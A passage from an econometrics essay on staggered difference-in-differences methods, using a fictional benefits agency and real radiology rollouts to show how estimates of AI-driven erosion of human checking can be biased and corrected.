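For many years, researchers with staggered data mostly skipped the separate effects and ran a two-way fixed effects regression:

Y_it = α_i + λ_t + βD_it + ε_it

Each site i has its own level α_i, each year t has its own shift λ_t, and D_it is 1 once the site has the AI and 0 before. The coefficient β is meant to measure the AI's effect. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2021), in *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, found at least one regression of this type in 26 of 100 highly cited papers from the *American Economic Review*. With two sites and two years, β equals the difference-in-differences estimate. Researchers assumed that β would remain a sensible average with more sites and more adoption dates.

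For the agency's two sites over three years, β is the average of two comparisons. Between years 1 and 2, the early site adopts and the late site waits:

(65 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −5

Between years 2 and 3, the late site adopts, and the regression uses the early site as its control:

(65 − 70) − (50 − 65) = −5 + 15 = +10

The AI lowered the share of mistakes caught at both sites in every year they used it, yet the regression gives an average gain of 2.5 points.

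The problem comes from comparing the sites between years 2 and 3. The early site already had the AI and was getting worse because of it. The regression uses that site's 15-point fall as the estimate of what would have happened at the late site without the AI, so the late site's 5-point fall looks like an improvement. In their survey, De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille credit Borusyak and Jaravel with the name "forbidden comparisons" for comparisons like this, which use already-treated sites as controls.

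The same result can be written as a weighted sum of the true effects. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects*, worked out the weights for this layout of two groups and three periods:

β = 1 × (early site, year 2) + ½ × (late site, year 3) − ½ × (early site, year 3)

β = 1 × (−5) + ½ × (−5) − ½ × (−20) = +2.5

The largest harm gets a negative weight, so it counts as a benefit. The regression predicts whether each site has the AI in each year (1 if it does, 0 if not), then subtracts that prediction from the actual value. The early site has the AI in two years out of three, and every site has it in year 3. Adding these two shares and subtracting the overall share of 1/2 gives a predicted value of 2/3 + 1 − 1/2 = 7/6 for the early site in year 3. The actual value is 1, so the remainder is −1/6, which makes the weight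 negative.

The regression fails because the AI's effect changes with exposure. If the AI had lowered the early site's figure by 5 points to 65% and it had stayed there, the comparison between years 2 and 3 would have given −5 and the regression would have been right. Suppose instead that the AI lowers each site's figure by d points in its first year of use, and the early site's by a further k points in its second. Then β = −d + k/2, which is positive whenever k is more than twice d. Erosion that starts small and then accelerates, as one would expect if people slowly stop checking or lose practice, can therefore appear as an improvement. If the harm fades, β is wrong in the other direction. With a loss of 20 points that shrinks to 5, β would be −27.5, a larger loss than either site had in any year.

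Including sites that never adopt reduces the problem. With the third site in the data, β becomes −5. The sign is right, but the estimate is half the true average of −10 because the early site's 20-point loss gets zero weight. Even with a very large number of sites that never adopt, β would be −8.75.

Jakiela (2021), in *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects*, shows where negative weights tend to fall in practice. She studied 15 African countries that abolished primary school fees at different times. In her analysis of primary enrolment, 50 of the 193 country-years with free schooling had negative weights, and 44 of those 50 belonged to the first five countries to abolish fees. In a study of AI, the corresponding observations would be the later years at the sites that adopted early, where staff have relied on the AI longest. Jakiela suggests checking whether the result holds without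 the last years of data. This is useful, but a researcher looking for slow erosion can't leave those years out of the main analysis, because they contain most of the evidence.

### Choosing better comparisons

Econometricians have proposed several replacements for the regression. All of them avoid using sites that already have the AI as controls for new adopters, but they differ in which other data they use.

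Callaway and Sant'Anna's method estimates each cohort-time effect separately, as described above. The controls can be only the sites that never adopt, or all sites that haven't adopted yet. The second choice gives more data, but it assumes that without adoption, outcomes at this year's adopters would have changed in the same way as at sites due to adopt next year. The method can also adjust for differences between sites, such as their size or the kinds of claims they handle. It measures every change from the last year before adoption, so an unusual result in that year affects all later estimates.

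In *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018), Sun and Abraham examined the event-study version of the older regression, which allows for growing effects by using a separate coefficient for each number of years since adoption. They showed that if the effect differs between cohorts, the coefficient for a given year can still pick up effects from other years. Their estimator gives each cohort its own coefficients and then averages them, weighting by cohort size. The controls are the sites that never adopt. If every site adopts, the last cohort is the control, and the analysis has to stop when that cohort gets the AI.

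Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess use a different method, called imputation, in *Revisiting Event Study Designs* (2021). They fit the site levels and year shifts using only observations without the AI, including the adopters' own earlier years. They then use these estimates to predict what each adopter would have recorded without the AI, and subtract the prediction from what it did record. Imputation uses all the years before adoption, which makes it more precise when there are many of them, but it requires parallel trends to hold throughout those years as well. *High Volume Low Complexity Surgical Hubs in England* (2026) used imputation because its hospitals had long records from before adoption and few of them adopted at any one time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) used it to study open-source software projects that adopted the AI coding tool Cursor at different dates.

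De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's 2020 estimator compares sites whose AI use changes from one year to the next with sites whose use stays the same. It can also use data from sites that switch the AI off again. But it measures only the immediate effect of a switch, so in the agency example it would detect the 5-point losses but not the 20-point one. A later estimator, in *Difference-in-Differences Estimators of Intertemporal Treatment Effects* (2020), allows for effects that build up over time, so it is better suited to measuring erosion.

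In a stacked design, researchers make a small dataset for each cohort, containing that cohort and the sites that remain without the AI throughout a fixed window, such as two years before and three years after the cohort's adoption. They then combine the datasets and run a single regression, with separate site levels and year shifts for each dataset. A site still waiting for the AI may appear in several datasets, so the standard errors have to account for that. Unless researchers reweight the data, the regression may also give some cohorts more influence than their size justifies. A long window is best for detecting slow erosion, but it excludes the most recent adopters and leaves fewer waiting sites.

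These methods usually give less precise estimates than the older regression because they leave out some comparisons or estimate many more effects. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, used AI agents to rerun 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers. On average, standard errors were 40% larger with an estimator like Callaway and Sant'Anna's and 9% larger with imputation. A study would need about twice as many sites to make up for a 40% larger standard error.

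Many AI rollouts have too few sites for any of these methods to work well. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues ran simulations with 30, 50 and 100 clusters, which are groups, such as clinics, whose members adopt together. When they estimated cohort-time effects with 30 clusters, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect less than 95% of the time for every method, and only 60% to 85% of the time for one of them. Adding clusters helped more reliably than adding people to existing ones. The radiology rollout that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe had eight sites, so it is effectively a small study even if it covers many scans.

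### When the older regression is good enough

Because the replacements are less precise, it helps to know how often they change the answer. Hull compared them with two-way fixed effects in ten economics journals. Proserpio (2026), in *Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?*, repeated the comparison with 355 analyses from 40 papers in two business journals.

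| Older regression compared with | Correlation of estimates | Estimates with opposite signs | Opposite signs and a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callaway–Sant'Anna type, economics | 0.89 | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Imputation, economics | 0.93 | 12.0% | 2.8% |
| Callaway–Sant'Anna type, business | 0.61 | 25.1% | 10.2% |
| Imputation, business | 0.70 | 18.0% | 7.2% |

Hull's results are fairly reassuring. After allowing for noise, he estimates that the older regression gives a statistically significant result with the wrong sign between 0.7% and 2.4% of the time. Negative weights made up only 1.4% of the total weight in the typical study. They make up 25% in the agency example, so it is an extreme case.

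A study of AI advice may be closer to that extreme than to Hull's typical paper. Hull found more sign reversals when more units already had the treatment at the start of the data. With imputation, he found fewer when more units never got it. Organisations often start keeping good records only after they have adopted an AI, and may then roll it out everywhere. The business papers are also closer in subject to a study of AI advice, since they often concern decisions by firms and platforms. Proserpio notes that early adopters of a feature may respond to it differently from late adopters. He found disagreement concentrated in data where units enter and leave, and in designs where every unit eventually gets the treatment. However, his sample is small, and removing a single paper can change some of the figures a lot.

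Researchers can also check their own data with a measure proposed by De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, which divides the size of β by the standard deviation of the weights, scaled so that they average 1. The result is the smallest standard deviation of the true effects at which their average could have the opposite sign from β. For the agency it is 2.5 / 1.87, or about 1.3 points. If the effects vary by at least that much between sites and years, their average could be harmful even though the estimate shows a gain. The true effects of −5, −20 and −5 have a standard deviation of about 7, which is well above this threshold.

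Lal (2025), in *When can we get away with using the two-way fixed effects regression?*, offers a test of whether all cohorts follow the same path after adoption. If they do, the event-study version of the older regression gives the right answer and is more precise than the alternatives. But passing this test doesn't make the single coefficient β reliable when the effect grows with exposure. The agency's two sites both lose 5 points in their first year, and nothing in the example suggests that their paths differ, yet β is +2.5. Lal has a separate test for whether the effect is the same in every year after adoption, which is the condition that matters for β. In simulations, this second test was noticeably worse at detecting effects that grow quickly and then level off.

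Arora and Wagle (2026), in *Partial Homogeneity in Staggered Difference-in-Differences*, recover some of the lost precision without going back to a single coefficient. They use the data to estimate which cohort-time effects are equal and pool only those. In their simulation, this cut the variance of the estimates by 26% to 52%, provided the remaining effects were far enough apart to distinguish. That condition is hard to meet when erosion is slow and each year's effect is only slightly worse than the last, so the method might merge a gradual decline into a few flat steps. For this question, an event study with clean controls should be the main result, and the older regression is at most a check on it.

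### Testing for parallel trends

Better comparisons remove the problem of growing effects but still assume parallel trends. The usual check is whether outcomes at early and late sites were already diverging before the early sites adopted the AI. If the share of mistakes caught at early sites had already been falling for three years relative to late sites, a further fall after adoption would be weak evidence that the AI caused it.

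A reassuring result from this check often means little because the test has low power, so it often misses a real difference. Suppose the early sites have been losing 1 point a year relative to the waiting sites for a reason unrelated to the AI, such as the retirement of experienced staff. Over the two years before adoption, the true gap grows by 2 points. If the standard error is also 2 points, researchers have about a 17% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the drift continues, it will amount to 4 points in the fourth year after the baseline. With the same standard error, researchers will then have about a 52% chance of finding a significant "effect" of the AI even though it had none.

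Trusting only the studies that pass the test can make the results less reliable. Some studies pass only because chance hid a real drift between the groups, and the same chance results affect the baseline for the later estimates. Lal notes that this practice is common but tends to distort results. Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess recommend estimating the effect separately from the test, which reduces this distortion.

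The older event-study regression is an especially poor basis for the test for parallel trends. Sun and Abraham showed that its coefficients for the years before adoption can be contaminated by effects from the years after it, so they don't reliably show whether trends are parallel. In one of Lal's simulations, adoption was random and trends were parallel by construction, but the regression still showed an apparent violation. Researchers should take the estimates for earlier years from one of the newer methods instead. Even a perfect test couldn't rule out another change at the same time as the AI arrived, such as a new manager or a higher caseload target. Randomising the adoption dates deals with that problem more directly.

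### How large a violation would change the conclusion?

Researchers can ask how far from parallel the groups' trends would have to be to overturn a result. Rambachan and Roth developed the standard way to do this in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023). One version assumes that, without the AI advice, the gap between the groups would have moved in any year after adoption by at most M times its largest yearly movement before adoption. M = 0 assumes parallel trends, and M = 1 allows yearly movements as large as the largest one before adoption.

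Suppose the agency has several years of earlier audits, and the gap between early and waiting sites never changed by more than 2 points in a year. With M = 1, the possible error is 2 points in the first year after the baseline and 4 points in the second, because violations can add up from year to year. Ignoring sampling error, the first-year estimate of −5 becomes a range from −7 to −3, and the second-year estimate of −20 becomes a range from −24 to −16. The first-year harm could be zero only if M were at least 2.5, and the second-year harm only if M were at least 5. Readers can then judge whether a disturbance that large is plausible.

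The method is much worse at detecting slow, steady erosion. Suppose the AI lowers the share of mistakes caught by 1 point every year. After five years the estimate is −5, but with M = 1 the possible error has grown to 10 points, so the range runs from −15 to +5. Waiting longer doesn't help because the estimated harm and the possible error grow in proportion. The agency would do better to make the comparison steadier, for example by auditing more files each year or choosing waiting sites with a more similar mix of claims.

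Another version assumes that any drift before adoption would have continued at roughly the same pace, and limits how much that pace could change from one year to the next. Suppose the early sites were losing 1 point a year relative to the others before adoption and 3 points a year afterwards. If the earlier drift would have continued unchanged, the AI accounts for a loss of 2 points a year, or 8 points after four years. If the pace of that drift could have changed by up to half a point each year, the estimated effect after four years is between −13 and −3 points. This version can be more useful for measuring erosion, because a decline that begins or speeds up when the AI arrives is a change in pace. But drifts in offices don't always continue smoothly, and the range widens quickly when researchers allow larger changes.

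Both versions normally assume that staff didn't react before adoption. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) relaxes this assumption and parallel trends together, including for staggered adoption. In its formula, the true effect equals the difference-in-differences estimate, plus any effect of anticipation in the baseline year, minus the accumulated difference in trends. Suppose the estimate is −5, anticipation had already lowered the early site's baseline by 2 points, and without the AI the site would have fallen by 3 points relative to the others. The true effect is then −5 − 2 + 3 = −4. The two errors nearly cancel here, but if the site would instead have risen by 3 points relative to the others, the true effect would be −10. It is much easier to judge how large the anticipation effect could be if the agency records when it announced the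 AI, trained its staff and switched the system on.

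## What goes wrong when the thing being adopted is AI?

Staggered-adoption designs suit a change such as the abolition of school fees, which happens on a known date and is much the same policy five years later. An AI advisor is harder to study because the benefits agency may give it first to the sites that are struggling most, caseworkers elsewhere may already be using a chatbot, and the vendor may replace the model without changing its name. Some of these problems exaggerate erosion and others hide it, and the newer estimators don't solve them on their own.

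### Sites often adopt when they are in trouble

Say the early site got the AI first because several of its caseworkers had quit. The remaining caseworkers have less time for each claim, so the share of mistakes they catch would have fallen from 70% to 66% even without the AI. The AI lowers it by another 2 points, to 64%. If the share at the waiting site stays at 70%, the estimate is (64 − 70) − (70 − 70) = −6 points, three times the AI's true effect.

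A temporary crisis has the opposite effect. If a winter of staff sickness had pushed the site down to 64% and managers had bought the AI in response, the site would have recovered to 70% the next year even without the AI. An AI that lowers the figure by 4 points would leave the site at 66%, which would seem like a gain of 2 points compared with the bad winter.

Parallel trends can hold even when sites choose when to adopt. Permanent differences in level between sites don't violate it, and *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) shows that even some selection on temporary shocks is compatible with it. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out what the assumption requires under different motives for adopting. If adoption might depend on anything, including problems that managers foresee, parallel trends is guaranteed only if every site would have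 changed by the same amount without the AI. They call this a "no-free-lunch" result. If managers react only to past and permanent conditions, the weaker requirement that shocks last is enough. A site that is 6 points below its normal level this year must, on average, still be 6 points below it next year, which is not the case after the winter of sickness.

Ghanem and colleagues also show how to estimate the bias from shocks that fade. In the simplest case, it is the gap between the groups before adoption multiplied by the fraction of such a gap that usually closes. If the early sites start 6 points below the waiting sites, and earlier audits show that a third of a gap like this closes within a year, the early sites would have gained 2 points on the others without the AI. The estimate therefore understates any harm from the AI by 2 points. Groups that start level have no such bias, so it helps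 to choose waiting sites that resemble the adopters. When Ghanem and colleagues reanalysed the expansion of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, adjusting for differences between states removed almost all of the starting gap. Adjustment doesn't help if managers adopted the AI because they foresaw a problem that hadn't yet shown up in the data.

Researchers often match each adopter to similar sites that never adopt, then run the older two-way fixed effects regression on the matched sample. Liu and Vazquez-Bare (2026), in *Post-Matching Two-Way Fixed Effects Estimation*, list 22 papers in leading economics and political science journals that do some version of this. They show that the results are biased when adoption dates differ, even if the effect is the same everywhere and never changes, because the regression also compares early adopters with late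 ones, which were not matched to each other. They propose comparing each cohort separately with its own matched sites that never adopt, a method that can't be used if every site eventually adopts.

It also makes sense to adjust for caseload before adoption, but caseload afterwards may be a result of the AI, because managers who see claims moving faster may assign more of them. If so, the heavier load is one of the ways the AI reduces checking, and adjusting for it would remove part of the harm from the estimate. *Difference-in-differences with "bad controls"* (2026) explains why no simple adjustment works here. The right one would use the caseload that adopters would have had without the AI, which nobody observes.

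The best remedy is an adoption date unrelated to conditions at the site. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), which studies how AI coding tools affect hiring, relies on procurement cycles fixed before firms adopted the tools. The benefits agency could do something similar if each site had to wait for its old software contract to run out. Without such dates, the problem can be large. The same paper estimates that economic contractions in particular occupations account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring since 2022. In a simple comparison of occupations more and less exposed to AI, those contractions could look like an effect of AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) raises a similar worry about European workplaces, where people whose jobs were already changing may be the ones who take up AI.

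Staggering a rollout for practical reasons doesn't make the dates random either. Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues describe a Hawaiian health insurer that introduced a new payment system in stages because of logistical constraints. The insurer still chose the first physician organisations for their geographical spread and range of quality scores, and providers that joined in 2016 were more often urban than those that joined in 2017.

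### Staff may already be using chatbots

An official adoption date is a poor guide to when people began using AI, because a hospital that hasn't bought an AI advisor may still have many doctors who consult one. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (October 2026) reports that monthly active users of OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinical questions, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Just over half of their queries concerned clinical decisions.

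Some of this use breaks the rules. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software company that sells AI tools for healthcare, surveyed 518 US healthcare staff in December 2025. It found that 17% of all respondents and 15% of doctors had used an unauthorised AI tool, and that one in ten respondents had used one for direct patient care, according to Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools*. Swedish doctors described such use as early as the winter of 2023–24. Petersson and Holmén (2026), in *Shadow AI in Swedish Health Care*, analysed free-text answers from a survey of 357 physicians, some of whom consulted unauthorised tools for a second opinion, such as on rare cases.

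Estimates of hidden AI use at work depend on how it is defined. In a Deloitte survey of 25,000 UK workers in May and June 2026, almost a third used generative AI without their employer's knowledge, according to Telecompaper's *New Deloitte study highlights scale of shadow AI use by UK workers*. Claims Journal's *UK Workers Hide AI Use From Their Bosses, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) uses a stricter definition and reports that almost one in ten had used a tool that their employer had banned or would disapprove of. The broader figure matters more for a study of erosion, because a chatbot can lead someone to check less carefully whether or not their employer approves.

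Suppose the AI really lowers the share of mistakes caught by 8 points, from 70% to 62%. Between the baseline year and the follow-up, a quarter of the caseworkers at the waiting sites start using a chatbot, which has the same effect on them. The average at the waiting sites falls by a quarter of 8, or 2 points:

(62 − 70) − (68 − 70) = −6

If a quarter of the caseworkers at the adopting site had also been using a chatbot in the baseline year, that site would have started at 68% rather than 70%. Its own fall would be only 6 points and the estimate would be −4, half the true effect. More generally, if the effect is the same for everyone and doesn't change with time,

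estimate = true effect × (1 − p − q)

Here p is the share of staff at adopting sites who already used AI in the baseline year, and q is the share at waiting sites who started using it between then and the follow-up. Staff at waiting sites who started before the baseline year don't bias the comparison if they have stopped getting worse, because they don't contribute to the change. If they are still getting worse, they add to the decline at the waiting sites, which hides more of the harm.

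Augustin, Gutknecht and Liu (2025), in *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation*, analyse both errors formally. In one of their simulations, the true effect averaged 4 and about half the groups had started one period before their recorded date. A standard estimator designed for staggered adoption understated the effect by about 2.3. This bias was as large with 600 groups as with 100, so collecting more data of the same kind would not have helped.

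Augustin and colleagues propose a two-step test. Researchers first compare trends among adopters and waiting groups in early periods when nobody could have been exposed. If those trends look parallel, they repeat the comparison for the period just before recorded adoption, where a gap suggests that some people had started early. Augustin and colleagues applied the test to Indonesian schools that voluntarily adopted computer-based exams meant to prevent cheating. They estimated that about 15% of schools had changed their behaviour ahead of time in 2018 and up to 30% in 2019, although the tests suggested that trends weren't quite parallel for at least one cohort.

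Their corrected estimators add back the missing part of the effect. But the corrections assume that early exposure occurs only in the period just before the recorded date, and that groups that never adopt have no exposure. Neither assumption is likely to hold for chatbots, which staff may have used for years at sites that never buy one.

A study of AI advice therefore needs to measure unofficial use at every site, not only the adopters, through anonymous surveys or network logs. A baseline from before late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would also avoid most early exposure at the adopting sites. With good measurements, the agency could divide its estimate of −6 by 0.75 and recover −8. If it knew only that 10% to 30% of staff at the waiting sites had started using chatbots, it could report a range from −6.7 to −8.6.

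This correction still assumes that the chatbot and the official AI have the same effect, and it doesn't account for why people turn to chatbots. Half of the respondents in the US healthcare survey cited a need for faster workflows (Wolters Kluwer, 2026), so unofficial use may be highest where staff are already too busy to check properly. An agency that can't measure unofficial use can still estimate what its official AI adds to whatever staff were already doing. That estimate helps in deciding whether to keep the official AI, but it may be much smaller than the total effect of AI on their work.

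### The model changes under the same name

The AI that a site uses in its third year may be very different from the one it bought, even if the brand is the same. An update can hide erosion. If the early site loses 6 points because caseworkers' checking weakens, but gains 4 because a new version flags missing rent receipts, its overall loss is only 2 points. An update that introduces new errors would make the caseworkers look worse than they are.

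Updates also interfere with comparisons between cohorts. Sites that adopted in year 2 may have spent a year with the old version, while those that adopted in year 3 started with the new one. If the year 3 cohort declines less in its first year, the reason may be more careful staff or a better model.

The timing of a change can help show whether an update or habit caused it. An update usually reaches all users at once, so a jump in the same month at every site with the AI suggests an update. Habit is the likelier cause if each site starts to decline about a year after its own adoption, because habits develop from that date.

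Researchers can also treat the update as a second event. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (2024), a general methods paper, estimates the combined effect of two events for units that share both event dates, using only units that neither event has reached as controls. Separating the update's effect from that of the original adoption would require the agency to delay the update at some sites, which it might not want to do if the new version is better. An easier option is to keep running the old version in the background on the same files. Researchers could then identify the errors that both versions make and check whether caseworkers catch fewer of them.

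### Staff leave, join and move between sites

Suppose a site has ten caseworkers who handle equal numbers of claims. Five are experienced and catch 80% of mistakes, and five are new and catch 60%, so the site catches 70%. If two of the experienced caseworkers retire and two newcomers replace them, the site's catch rate drops to 66%, although nobody's work has changed. If the site had instead lost two newcomers and not replaced them, its catch rate would have risen to 72.5%, which could hide a real decline among those who stayed.

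Adopting AI may itself change the makeup of a staff. The firms in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* hired fewer early-career workers after adopting AI coding tools, but people didn't leave at a higher rate. If an agency did the same, its staff would gradually become more experienced, and the average quality of their checking might improve even as each person's checking got worse. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), in a version with US data up to 2026, found that average pay and working hours had shifted in occupations where exposure to AI had grown. The shifts came from changes in who held the jobs and in the mix of full-time and part-time positions, rather than from higher pay or longer hours for a given worker.

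The bias can go in either direction, and it also arises outside AI. *Difference-in-Differences with Compositional Changes* (Sant'Anna and Xu, 2023) gives the example of a study of the file-sharing service Napster's effect on spending on recorded music. Early internet users tended to be younger and richer, while later ones were more varied and included more households that would never have spent much on music. Average spending among internet users would therefore have fallen even if Napster had changed nobody's habits.

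Their test compares an estimate that allows for a changing mix with one that assumes a constant mix. A large difference between the two suggests that assuming a constant mix may bias the results. The estimate that allows for change is more robust but less precise, so it helps to know when it isn't needed. In a study of how lower tariffs affected corruption in trade between South Africa and Mozambique, the two estimates did not differ significantly.

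The simplest remedy when measuring erosion is to follow the same people from before adoption to after it, and to report their results separately from the site's average. But those who stay may be unusual, since people who dislike the AI may leave sooner. The mix of claims also needs attention, because if the agency lets the AI approve easy claims by itself, only the hard ones reach the caseworkers, who will catch a smaller share of mistakes even if they are as careful as before.

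People who work at more than one site cause a different error. A caseworker who uses the AI for half the week may bring the habit of skimming files to a site still waiting for the AI. If such people handle a fifth of the waiting site's claims and lose the full 5 points there, the waiting site falls by 1 point and the estimate shrinks from −5 to −4. Augustin and colleagues point out that such spillovers bias results in the same way as unrecorded early adoption. Their example is Pennsylvanians who cross into New York to buy cannabis, which makes Pennsylvania a poor control for New York's legalisation. Spillovers can also exaggerate erosion. If the shared staff have learned from the AI to look for missing receipts, the waiting site improves and the early site looks worse by comparison.

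An agency that records who handled each claim can leave shared staff out of the control group. It can also treat all sites that share staff as a single unit, although this leaves fewer units to compare. Comparing waiting sites that share staff with an early site to those that don't gives a rough estimate of the spillover.

### Some people barely use it

Staff at a site that has the AI can use it for every claim or for none. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) studied an online marketplace where workers could use an AI tool to write their job applications. Among workers with access, 47.1% used it for fewer than a tenth of their applications and 25.9% for more than nine-tenths, so an average level of use would have described few of them.

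If the agency's staff behaved in this way, a quarter of them might rely on the AI for nearly everything and see their rate of catching mistakes fall by 20 points, while the rest ignored it and caught as many as before. The site's figure would fall by 5 points. That is the correct effect of making the AI available, but it makes a severe problem among a quarter of the staff look like a mild one shared by everyone.

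Growing use of the AI can also look like growing carelessness. Suppose the share of mistakes caseworkers catch is always 20 percentage points lower on claims where they consult the AI. If they consult it on 10% of claims in the first year and 30% in the third, the site's overall catch rate will be 2 points lower in the first year, and 6 points lower in the third, than it would be without the AI. An event study would show a steady decline, even though caseworkers rely on each piece of advice no more than they did at the start.

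Asking people which AI tools they use is an unreliable way to measure use. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 9% of doctors weren't sure which AI applications their practice offered. The word "AI" also covered very different tools, since 39% of doctors used it to summarise research and standards of care but only 17% used it to assist with diagnosis. Logs that record whether someone opened the advice on each case are much more reliable.

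Even with good logs, simply comparing heavy and light users can mislead, because people choose how much to use the AI. The heaviest users may be those with the most claims and the least time. Researchers can keep the effect of the AI's availability as the main result and then examine use, for instance by checking whether the decline is concentrated in people who were no busier than their colleagues before adoption.

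### Researchers learn the truth about only some decisions

Auditors at the fictional agency review a random sample of files, so they learn about mistakes whether or not anyone complains. Most organisations have no such sample. A court learns whether a defendant would have come back for trial only if the judge released him, and a hospital often learns that a radiologist missed a clot only if the patient has another scan. Organisations could manage this if the unseen cases stayed the same, but the AI can change which cases go unseen.

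Suppose radiologists at a hospital miss 100 clots a year and doctors rescan 30% of those patients, so the hospital finds out about 30 misses. After the AI arrives, radiologists miss 150 clots, but the AI's grey markers reassure the doctors, who now rescan only 20% of the patients with a missed clot. The hospital still finds out about 30 misses, so its count shows no change even though the actual number has risen by half. If the AI had instead made doctors more suspicious, they would have ordered more scans and found more old mistakes, and the radiologists would have seemed to be getting worse. In court, a risk score that persuades judges to detain more of the riskier defendants would reduce the number who fail to appear, even if judges had stopped thinking about the cases.

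One response is to study only the cases whose outcome would become known with or without the AI. *Difference-in-Differences with Sample Selection* (2024) develops this idea and extends it to staggered adoption, but there the qualifying cases may be quite different across cohorts and years. The first-year estimate might mostly concern very ill patients and the third-year estimate healthier ones, so a worsening trend between them wouldn't necessarily mean that anyone's checking had got worse.

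A random audit is simpler and needs fewer assumptions. Each year, the hospital could have a second radiologist reread 300 randomly chosen scans without seeing the AI's result or the first report. Because the scans are chosen at random, the AI couldn't affect which ones she rereads. The audit has to start before adoption and include the waiting sites.

### Few sites and few dates

An agency may have thousands of audited files and still have very little evidence about the AI, because everyone at a site shares the same manager, office and local problems. Suppose auditors examine 4,000 mistakes at each of two sites in each of two years. If each mistake is treated as independent evidence, the standard error of the difference-in-differences estimate is about 1.4 points, and a fall of 5 points looks convincing. But if each site's figure also moves up or down by about 3 points a year for local reasons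 unrelated to the AI, the true standard error is about 6 points. The fall could then easily be chance, and auditing ten times as many files would barely reduce the error.

This problem makes researchers too confident in the estimate without biasing it. The usual fix, calculating standard errors by site, works well only with many sites. Software can make the problem worse. In simulations by Ulloa-Pérez and colleagues, the method whose confidence intervals most often missed the true effect used software that ignored the grouping of people into sites when averaging results. Liu and Vazquez-Bare add that matching introduces its own uncertainty, and that ignoring it can make standard errors too large or too small.

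With few sites, researchers can swap the adoption dates between sites in every possible way and count how often a made-up assignment gives a result as extreme as the real one. If four of eight sites adopt, there are 70 ways to choose the four, so the real assignment could stand out clearly. If two of four sites adopt, there are only six ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six. The check works only if every site was equally likely to adopt first, which is false if the agency started with the sites in trouble.

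Even with the same number of sites, introducing the AI on more dates, spread over a year, makes it less likely that some other change coincided with its introduction at every site.

### When nearly everyone has adopted

The share of US doctors who reported no AI use in their practice fell from 34% in 2024 to 19% in 2026, according to the American Medical Association. Researchers are losing the non-users who serve as a comparison group just as the long-run effects start to matter. Those who remain are also becoming less typical. A clinic that still has no AI in 2028 may be very small or short of money, and there may be no good reason to expect it to change as other clinics do.

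Once every site has the AI, comparing early with late adopters shows only how much further the early ones have gone. At the agency's two sites, the true effects in year 3 were −20 at the early site and −5 at the late one. The change since year 1 therefore differs by

−20 − (−5) = −15 points

To get from −15 to the full effect of −20, researchers need to know how much the AI changed the late site. They can assume that the AI's first-year effect there was the same as at the early site, where it was −5. That effect was measured while the late site was still a clean control. Adding −5 to −15 gives the correct −20.

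That assumption is easy to doubt when the technology is changing. The late site might have started with a better model, or its staff might have heard about the early site's mistakes. If the AI had lowered the late site's figure by only 1 point, the difference would have been −19, and the same calculation would have given −24. A worse model at the late site, or a larger drop there for some other reason, would have made the result too small.

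Some agencies can avoid the problem by deciding in advance to keep a few sites, teams or types of claim without the AI for several years. Choosing them at random would also prevent the last controls from being unusual cases. If the AI is good, these groups miss its benefits, and the comparison is much less informative if they secretly use chatbots. An organisation that has already finished its rollout can still withhold the AI from some people for a while, but this measures how they work without it after years of use rather than how they would have worked if they had never used it.

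### Direction of the bias and possible remedies

In the table, "hides" means that an estimate shows less erosion than occurred, and "exaggerates" means that it shows more.

| Threat | Effect on the estimate | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Sites adopt when in trouble | Exaggerates if the trouble is growing, hides if it is passing | Use dates set for unrelated reasons, and controls that start level |
| Staff already use chatbots | Usually hides | Measure use at every site, and take a baseline from before chatbots |
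| The vendor updates the model | Either | Record versions, and delay updates at some sites |
| Staff or cases change | Either | Follow the same people on similar cases |
| Staff work at several sites | Usually hides | Exclude shared staff, or treat linked sites as one |
| Use varies between people | Hides severe erosion among heavy users | Log use for each case |
| The truth emerges for only some cases | Either | Audit a random sample, starting before adoption |
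| Few sites or dates | No fixed direction, but too much confidence | Add sites and dates, and test reassigned dates |
| No controls remain | Long-run effect unknown, or wrong in either direction if cohorts differ | Keep some randomly chosen sites without the AI |

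## Do clinicians override AI less as they get used to it?

Radiologists in the hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting lung clots overrode it less often after the first year. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied 117,063 scans and the 389 radiologists who signed the reports, from seven years before the first site adopted the AI until August 2024. In the first year of the rollout, radiologists reported no clot in nearly 30% of the cases where the AI flagged one. By the second year this rate had fallen to 12–13%, and it then stayed roughly level. When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed with it in 2–3% of cases throughout.

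Whether the fall is good news depends on how often the flags are wrong. If 10 of every 100 flags are false alarms, radiologists who reject 30 are dismissing at least 20 real clots, so rejecting only 12 is safer. But if 30 are false alarms, radiologists who reject 12 are accepting at least 18 false ones, and some patients will take blood thinners for clots they don't have. The paper has no independent check on the flags, and accuracy figures from elsewhere can't replace one. A meta-analysis it cites found that similar systems wrongly flag about 14% of scans without a clot, but the rate at this hospital must be lower, because the AI flagged only 10.7% of all scans, including those with clots.

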